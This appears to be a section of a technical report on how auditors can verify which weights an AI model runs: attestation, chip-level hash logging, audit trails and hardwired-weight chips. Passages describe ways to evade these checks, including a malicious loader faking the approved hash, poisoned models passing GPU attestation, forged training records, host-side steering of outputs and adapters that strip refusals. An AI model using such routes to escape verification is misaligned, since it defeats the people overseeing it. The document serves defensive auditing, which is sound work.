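The formula is the same as a hash chain's, but an intruder who can rewrite a chain stored in a file can't rewrite the register. Suppose the register holds `a3f0` after start-up (real values are much longer), and extending it with the approved model's hash gives `92c4`. If the server loads another model and records its hash, the register might hold `41e8` instead. To change that to `92c4`, the administrator would have to find a measurement that produces exactly that value, and nobody has a practical way to do so.

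Each program must measure the next one before starting it. The start-up firmware measures the operating system's loader, which measures the operating system, and so on up to the program that loads the weights. If a malicious program enters this sequence, its hash is in the register before it runs.

Weights are data, so the program that loads them has to measure them. A malicious loader could extend the register with the approved hash and then load a different file. An auditor therefore has to check the measurement of the loader itself before trusting the hash it recorded for the weights.

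Attestation delivers the result to the auditor. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with its register values, using a key that the administrator can't read. The random number prevents the administrator from replaying an earlier answer. The server also sends a list of everything it measured. The auditor recomputes the register values from this list and compares them with the signed ones, so a false list will not match.

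### What a GPU attests

NVIDIA brought attestation to AI hardware with the H100, a data-centre GPU it announced in 2022. In confidential computing, the H100 works with a virtual machine that runs on an Intel or AMD processor and whose memory the cloud company can't read. The GPU measures its firmware and settings as it starts, and signs a report of the measurements with a key built into the chip. The customer's software compares the report with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for its firmware and drivers, and sends data to the GPU only if they match.

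A valid GPU attestation report is evidence that the hardware is genuine, runs known firmware and is in protected mode. It doesn't cover the model's weights, which reach the GPU later as ordinary data, so a server with an approved model and a server with a poisoned one can produce the same measurements.

Systems that give running programs an identity in a data centre have a similar limit. Otsuka and colleagues note that these systems authenticate a container but not its content.

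For the attestation to include the weights, the loader has to do the following inside the protected virtual machine:

1. Check the GPU's report and set up an encrypted connection to the GPU.
2. Read the weights into protected memory one portion at a time, add each portion to a running hash, and send the same bytes to the GPU.
3. Compare the finished hash with the approved value, and stop if they differ.
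4. Extend a register of the virtual machine with the hash before answering any requests.
5. Give the auditor or customer a signed report that contains the register value and a fingerprint of the key for their encrypted connection.

Step 2 hashes and sends the same copy, so no one can swap it between the two operations. The fingerprint in step 5 ties the report to the machine that answers. Without it, an operator could present a report from a legitimate server while a different server answered the customer's questions.

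The register should also cover anything else that changes the model's behaviour. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that a service may combine several models, add-on weights and prompt templates while it runs. A report on the base weights alone would then be accurate but incomplete.

If somebody changes the weights after loading, the register keeps its old value. The loader can hash the weights again at intervals and extend the register with each result, but changes can still go undetected between checks.

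In 2025, several research groups showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protections of confidential computing. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. That position is reasonable for a customer worried about a remote intruder or another customer of the same cloud, but much less reassuring for a regulator who wants evidence from an AI company's own data centre, where the company controls physical access.

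### Shavit's proposal for chips that log weight hashes

Attestation shows which model a server loaded, but not how the developer trained it. In March 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard University, proposed a way to check training in his paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* He wanted governments to be able to verify that developers follow rules on large training runs, including rules in a future treaty, without seeing the developers' data and models.

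In his design, the firmware of each AI chip occasionally hashes the weights in the chip's memory and keeps the hash in a log that an inspector can read later. A large model is spread over many chips, so each hash usually covers only part of it. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including the data, the settings and a series of saved weights.

Inspectors later pick chips at random and read their logs. For each hash in the logs, the developer must identify the training run that produced it. The inspectors then repeat selected parts of that training on computers that both sides trust. If they start from one saved set of weights and use the declared data, they should arrive close to the next saved set. The saved weights must also match the hashes from the chips.

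Inspectors don't need to visit every chip. If a developer used 1,000 of its 100,000 chips for a forbidden run, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n is about

1 − 0.99ⁿ

A sample of 300 chips gives a 95% chance, provided that the firmware logged at least one hash on each chip during the run.

The scheme relies on the chip's firmware to log accurately, and the owner must not be able to replace the firmware or erase the log. Inspectors need a complete register of who has the chips, since a developer could otherwise train on hardware the inspectors don't know about. They also need a reliable way to recognise a false training record, which turned out to be difficult. Researchers introduced training records in 2021 under the name proof of learning, and others soon found ways to forge them.

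In 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud published tests for whether a developer has declared the true training data. One test relies on a model's tendency to do unusually well on data it has just seen. The tests caught the forgeries known at the time. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh addressed the small rounding differences between GPUs, which also cause problems in quantization. They recorded how one GPU rounded borderline results so that another could do the same, and got identical training results on three types of NVIDIA GPU. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, far fewer than a current frontier model.

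There has been less progress on the hardware. Researchers have since designed tamper-resistant enclosures and security processors for AI chips, but no AI chip on the market is publicly known to keep Shavit's log. Existing GPUs have signing keys and protected firmware, so a manufacturer could probably add a basic version of the log without designing a new chip. Protecting the log from an owner with a laboratory and months to attack it would be much harder, as the physical attacks of 2025 suggest.

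### Recording changes with AuditableLLM

A developer can already keep a similar history in software. *AuditableLLM* (2025), from the University of Technology Sydney, records every update to a model in a hash chain. The updates can be fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further, or unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training data. The tests used adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the base model stays unchanged.

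For update i, the program hashes the change in the weights to get dᵢ. It then combines this with a description mᵢ, which can include the type of update and the reason for it, and the time tᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(mᵢ ‖ dᵢ ‖ tᵢ))

An auditor can check the order and completeness of the chain without seeing the weights, but needs the weights from before and after each update to check that the recorded changes happened.

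In tests of the system with a 1-billion-parameter model on a single consumer GPU, logging added 3.4 milliseconds to a training step of about 60 milliseconds, a slowdown of 5.7%. Each record took up 611 bytes. Checking 1,000 records took about 0.04 seconds, and the checker found every deletion, reordering and corrupted hash in 20 trials of each.

Hashing took 97.1% of the added time, so the overhead is low mainly because adapters are small. If a developer retrained all the weights of a 14 GB model and logged every step, one processor core would need about 7 seconds per step to hash the change. Logging once every 1,000 steps would reduce the average to 7 milliseconds per step, but the record would no longer show the individual steps.

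*AuditableLLM* assumes that the developer carries out the updates as described but may later try to alter the log. It doesn't protect against a developer who trains a model in secret and then invents a consistent history for it. A witness can at least expose later changes to the recorded history. Shavit's chips would make such a history harder to invent, because it would have to match hashes that the developer couldn't change.

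Recording every change to a model's weights doesn't prevent changes. *AuditableLLM* would allow frequent updates if the program logged each one correctly. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) also describes a record of what changed, when, and who authorised it. A ban on changes is a separate commitment, which an auditor can test by checking that every attestation made during the ban contains the same hash.

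Whether to ban weight updates or only control them depends on what people have been told about the model. If a hospital approved a model after testing it, the test results apply only to the weights it tested, so even a well-documented update makes those results out of date. The hospital should insist on a fixed hash until it has tested the new version. A shop whose recommendation model learns from each week's sales can't ban updates, but it can require an approval and a log entry for each one.

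If a request to erase personal data forces a change to frozen weights, the operator should record why the hash changed and keep the old hash. An auditor can then still identify which model gave an answer before the change, even if the operator hasn't kept the old weights.

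## Weights built into chips in the 2020s

An auditor can use signatures and attestation to check which weights a server loaded, but a program could still overwrite the loaded copy in memory. In some recent chip designs, the factory builds the weights into the wiring instead of storing them in rewritable memory. These chips have no circuit that could change the weights, unlike a memory with a protect pin, which could carry out writes if the pin didn't block them.

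The designers of these chips mainly want speed and lower power use, and immutability is a by-product. The company Taalas claims that its hardwired chip, which holds a model with 8 billion parameters, generates 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second for one user. A GPU has to reread all the weights for each token, so to match that speed with 16-bit weights it would have to read 272 TB per second, while the RTX A6000 GPU reads less than 1 TB per second.

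### Computing in read-only memory

The simplest read-only memory stores data in its wiring. A factory prints a chip's layers through photomasks, which work like stencils and determine which wire each memory cell connects to. Game cartridges of the 1980s used such chips. Researchers have since put arithmetic circuits beside the cells, so a neural network's weights don't have to travel to a separate processor.

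*BitROM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that this worked for small image classifiers but not for language models. LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards, would need more than 1,000 cm² of silicon even with a 14-nanometre process, while a standard 300 mm wafer has about 700 cm².

BitROM is designed for BitNet, a type of language model whose weights can only be −1, 0 or +1. Each memory cell is a single transistor that stores two weights, one at each end. The factory sets each weight by connecting that end to one of three wires, which represent the three values. Changing a weight would require moving a connection inside the finished chip.

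Other parts of BitROM are rewritable. It stores the intermediate results that a language model needs for all the text so far, partly on the chip and partly in ordinary DRAM. It also has circuits for an adapter, which adjusts the fixed model to a task. Zhang and colleagues tested such an adapter on Falcon3-7B, a model with BitNet-style weights. The adapter added 0.22% more weights and raised the share of exactly correct answers on a reading test from 3.8% to 12.1%.

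### Six billion dollars of masks

Photomasks make larger models expensive to hardwire. Manufacturers of ordinary chips spread the cost of the masks over many identical copies, but if a hardwired model fills several chips, each chip needs different masks because it holds different weights.

*Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of building the weights of GPT-oss 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, into chips. If every weight had its own multiplication circuit, the model would cover 176,000 mm² on a 5-nanometre process and require more than 200 different chips. Each would need its own set of masks, at about $30 million a set, for a total of $6 billion.

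They reduced this by using the fact that GPT-oss stores its weights in 4 bits, which allow only 16 different values. Each artificial neuron in the model multiplies 2,880 inputs by their weights and adds the products. If three of those inputs have the weight 0.5, the circuit can add them first:

0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ = 0.5(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

Sorting the inputs into 16 groups reduces the multiplications a neuron needs from 2,880 to 16. An input's weight then depends only on which group its wire leads to. These wires run through a few of the upper metal layers, so everything below those layers can be the same on every chip.

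The design needs 16 chips, which share 60 of their 70 masks, so it takes 220 different masks (60 shared and 10 for each chip) instead of 1,120. Liu and colleagues estimate one-off costs of $184 million for the first version and $44.3 million for each later version with new weights. They calculated these figures from a circuit layout, not from manufactured chips.

### The Immutable Tensor Architecture

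Li proposed the Immutable Tensor Architecture for laptops and other small devices, to be made with older, cheaper manufacturing processes. It replaces general multipliers, which can multiply any two numbers, with circuits that each multiply by one fixed weight.

Take the weight 0.375, which is 1/4 + 1/8. Multiplying by it means

0.375x = x/4 + x/8

Dividing a binary number by 4 shifts its digits two places to the right, and dividing by 8 shifts them three places. On a chip, the wire for each digit can lead directly to its new position, so only the addition needs a logic circuit. If x is 40, the two shifts give 10 and 5, and the adder returns 15. Li puts this circuit at 16 gates (the basic elements of digital logic), compared with 250 for a general multiplier.

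Li estimates that Llama 2 7B would fill eight chips with a total area of 3,680 mm² and cost $165 per unit. A more cautious allowance for wiring raises the estimate to 18 chips, 7,885 mm² and about $350. One-off costs raise the $165 figure to $190 if a manufacturer makes 100,000 units, and to $415 if it makes 10,000.

These estimates come from one author's simulation, and some are hard to accept. Li calculates that storing the weights of a model with 1.1 billion parameters takes 528 mm², or 850 mm² with wiring and control circuits. Li then gives the final chip area after optimisation as 520 mm², which is less than the figure for the weights alone.

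Li also built a small prototype on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A single hardwired neuron with 64 inputs needed 45% fewer logic blocks than one with general multipliers. But a hardwired network with 16,384 weights needed 15 times as many blocks as the conventional version and didn't fit on the board. The conventional version presumably reuses a limited number of multipliers, while the hardwired one has a separate circuit for every weight.

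According to Li, copying the weights from such a chip would cost an attacker more than $50,000, compared with $2,000 for weights stored as software. The attacker would have to remove the chip's layers one at a time, photograph the wiring under an electron microscope and work out the weights. This figure doesn't measure how hard the weights are to alter.

A well-equipped laboratory can alter a finished chip. A focused ion beam, one of the tools Li lists for copying the weights, can also cut and join individual wires. But that would take a great deal of work for each chip, so an attacker would do better to change the design files before the factory makes the masks, which would put the altered weights in every chip. A buyer can check for this by sending test inputs to the chip and comparing its outputs with a simulation of the approved weights. This test would probably reveal altered weights,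 but it could miss an added circuit that reacts only to a rare input.

### What Taalas has released

In February 2026, Taalas, a Toronto company founded in 2023, launched a chatbot and an API that run on its HC1 chip, which has Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model hardwired into it. TSMC, a Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes the HC1 with a 6-nanometre process. The chip measures 815 mm², close to the largest size a factory can print in one piece.

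The speed of 17,000 tokens per second comes from *The path to ubiquitous AI*, the launch announcement by Taalas's chief executive, Bajic. Financial Express' *Taalas HC1 AI chip hype explained* reports measured speeds of 14,357 to 16,960 tokens per second. AI Central's *Hardwired* noted three weeks after the launch that nobody had published independent tests, though anyone can see that the chatbot is very fast.

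According to AI Central, the chip stores the weights in read-only memory and keeps the context (the text of the current conversation in processed form) and any adapters in fast rewritable memory.

Taalas changes only two of the chip's more than 100 layers for a new model, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Bajic promises new hardware two months after Taalas receives a model. The first hardware took much longer because the company was also developing the chip. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that Llama 3.1 8B dates from July 2024, so it was 19 months old when the chip launched.

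Taalas planned to follow Llama 3.1 8B with a mid-sized reasoning model on the HC1 in spring 2026 and a frontier model on its next chip, the HC2, in the winter. In February, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a chip for a 20-billion-parameter Llama model would come out in the summer, before the HC2. By August, it described the HC2 itself as a chip for models of about 20 billion parameters, which is far from frontier size. The company may have lowered its target, or the reports may have mixed up two chips. Llama 3.1 8B still appears to be the only model Taalas has released.

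The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026 and completed the purchase in November. AMD plans to use Taalas's technology alongside its own GPUs. According to a Russian news report, *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), the price could reach $2.9 billion, and AMD hasn't said which products will contain the technology or when they will go on sale.

### What stays changeable

Hardwired weights don't guarantee fixed behaviour. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the chip's model, makes this point about adapters. If W is a block of fixed weights and x is the input, an adapter adds the product of two much smaller blocks, A and B:

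y = Wx + BAx = (W + BA)x

The model therefore behaves as if its weights were W + BA. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, and a typical adapter for it has 131,072, or 0.8% as many. The chip prevents changes to W but not to the sum. An adapter can adapt the model to a customer's vocabulary, but it can also remove the model's refusal of harmful requests. An operator should treat permission to load adapters as permission to change the weights, and check each adapter's hash and signature as it would check those of the weights.

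Other changeable parts lie further from the weights.

| Changeable part | What an intruder could do with it |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Give the model different instructions, as in the Grok incident |
| Stored context | Remove a safety instruction or insert something the user never wrote |
| Output sampling | Choose words that the model considers unlikely |
| Attention, if the host computes it | Make the model ignore part of the text |
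| Choice of chip | Send the question to a different model |

Sampling turns the model's probabilities into a word. If the chip gives "no" a 95% probability and "yes" 4%, software outside the chip can still print "yes" every time.

Attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. In Li's design, the host computer calculates attention because the hardwired chip has no memory for the context. The host also does the sampling. For each token, the chip and the host exchange 832 KB of intermediate values, including a result the host returns at every layer. An intruder who controls the host could add the same small change to each of these results and so steer the model's answers, much as an edit to the weights would. HC1 stores the context on the chip, which probably gives such an intruder fewer opportunities to interfere.

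A remote customer can't see which chip produced an answer. A fast answer is weak evidence that it came from HC1, since Taalas says the chip runs the same model 73 times faster than NVIDIA's H200. But a smaller model might be just as fast, or the operator might own another hardwired chip with different weights. A chip that signed its answers with a built-in key would give stronger evidence, as long as the signature also covered the prompt and any adapter.

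### Compression before manufacture

To fit the model on one chip, Taalas rounded the weights Meta published from 16 bits to a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, so the weights in HC1 are not exactly the same. A 3-bit weight can take only eight values. Bajic acknowledges some loss of quality compared with running the model on a GPU, and The Kaitchup describes the loss as clear. Taalas will use 4-bit weights in HC2 to reduce it.

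In *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) used the public HC1 service to estimate the loss. They asked it to continue the openings of various documents and counted how often it chose a different token from the original 16-bit model. They then compared its answers with those of 35 compressed versions whose prediction error they had already measured. By their estimate, HC1's error is 14.6% higher than the original's (range 12.5% to 16.9%), which puts the 8-billion-parameter model at about the level of one with 1.7 billion. Both researchers work for Exstill, which is designing a competing chip, so an independent group should repeat the test.

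Rounding may also affect whether a model refuses a dangerous request or repeats private data. Safety tests on the published Llama 3.1 8B therefore don't automatically apply to HC1, even though nobody can tamper with the chip's weights. A manufacturer should evaluate the rounded weights before ordering the masks, and can do so on a GPU.

Models trained at low precision largely avoid the problem. BitNet's weights have only three values from the start, and OpenAI released GPT-oss with most of its weights in 4 bits. Li's Immutable Tensor Architecture would change a model more, because it sets every weight smaller than 1/64 to zero, which removes 15% to 25% of the weights in a typical compressed model. Li hasn't tested the accuracy of the result, and much of the paper's supporting evidence concerns 8-bit weights, although the design uses 4-bit ones.

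### Flaws that nobody can patch

Fixing a flaw in a hardwired model requires a new chip, whereas the developer of an ordinary model can send out a new file. Even if Taalas meets its two-month target, someone then has to replace the card in every server. New masks for the design by Liu and colleagues would cost $44.3 million before the factory made any replacement chips. Erasing personal data that a hardwired model had memorised would mean destroying the chips.

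Li expects hardwired models to suit products that are updated every one or two years, such as medical diagnosis software, cars and robots, but notes that Meta replaced Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 after only three months. An old chip can keep working long after its manufacturer stops recommending it, and the manufacturer can't revoke the weights in a resold chip.

Operators can work around some flaws by loading a corrective adapter, filtering prompts and answers, or sending risky questions to a GPU running a newer model. These measures may be enough for a single dangerous phrase, but they all depend on the changeable parts of the system, so an intruder who removes them brings the flaw back. Li suggests a compromise that hardwires 60 to 70% of the weights and keeps the rest in rewritable memory. Either the developer or an attacker could then do some retraining.

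For most operators, security alone doesn't justify hardwiring a model's weights. Researchers have so far demonstrated attacks that flip bits in a GPU's memory only in the laboratory, while developers regularly find faults in released models. A write-locked drive and repeated hash checks provide much of the same protection, and the operator can still replace the model the same day. Hardwiring also doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because the factory would copy the backdoor into every chip.

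Fixed weights are easier to justify in a device that spends years in other people's possession and does one narrow job. The owner of a sensor at a remote border crossing, for example, may not be able to check its memory regularly, and an intruder might have months to tamper with it. If the model only has to recognise vehicles, it may need few corrections. Even then, the owner should be able to switch the device off remotely.

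### Fixed architecture, loadable weights

In Exstill's design, Manohararajah and Thangarasa build only the model's architecture into the chip (the number of layers, their sizes and the order of the calculations) and leave the weights loadable. A customer can install a new model with the same architecture without buying new hardware. The chip stores the weights and the context next to the arithmetic circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them from external memory.

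The main design holds a model with 1.7 billion parameters and serves 12 users at about 20,000 tokens per second each. Manohararajah and Thangarasa estimate that it is 110 times as fast as NVIDIA's B300 with the same number of users and uses 1/690 as much energy per token. They measured the GPU but only simulated their own chip, which nobody has manufactured yet. They expect better-tuned GPU software to roughly halve both ratios.

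| Design | Weights | Status |
|---|---|---|
| BitROM | Fixed, with small adapters | Completed circuit layout |
| Design for GPT-oss 120B | Fixed | Estimates from a circuit layout |
| Immutable Tensor Architecture | Fixed | Simulation and a small prototype |
| Taalas HC1 | Fixed, with adapters | In use since February 2026 |
| Exstill | Loadable | Simulation |

If Exstill's figures are correct, a small model can reach HC1's speed without fixed weights. Fixed weights seem to save space, since HC1 fits 8 billion parameters on a chip about one and a half times as large as Exstill's. However, Exstill's chip also has to hold 12 long conversations.

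If a chip's weights are loadable, an intruder who controls the loading software could install a poisoned model with the right architecture, and the chip would run it at full speed. Keeping the weights on the chip at least removes the external memory that a Rowhammer attack would target. A manufacturer could also add a circuit that checks the weights' signature and then locks them until the next reset. The owner could then correct a flaw by restarting the chip and loading new weights, but software on the host computer could not change them between resets.

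### Physical foundation models

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Physical Foundation Models* for fixing much more than the weights in hardware. Companies used to need a different neural network for each task, which made fixed hardware impractical. A single large model can now do many tasks, and developers release a new version roughly once a year. Manufacturers could therefore build each version as a physical object and replace it with the next one.

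A hardwired digital chip still uses energy to move intermediate results around, especially for attention. Wright and colleagues propose making the material do most of the calculation. In one example, a factory writes a model's parameters into a block of glass as tiny variations in how strongly it bends light. Pulses of light carry the input into the block, the glass changes them as they pass through, and detectors read the output on the other side. They roughly estimate that such devices might hold 10¹⁵ parameters, about a thousand times as many as today's largest models, or even 10¹⁸. Nobody has built one close to this scale.

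A program couldn't rewrite the glass, but checking it would be difficult. Wright and colleagues calculate that reading 10¹⁸ parameters from an ordinary memory at 1 terabit per second would take 90 days, so even a stored copy would be impractical to hash before each use. The glass has no stored file to hash, so an inspector would have to judge it by its outputs on test inputs, and small manufacturing differences could make two blocks from the same design respond differently.

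Wright and colleagues suggest that programmable electronics beside the block could compensate for these differences and adapt the model to particular tasks. The electronics' settings would affect every answer, so an operator would have to protect them as carefully as the weights of an ordinary model.
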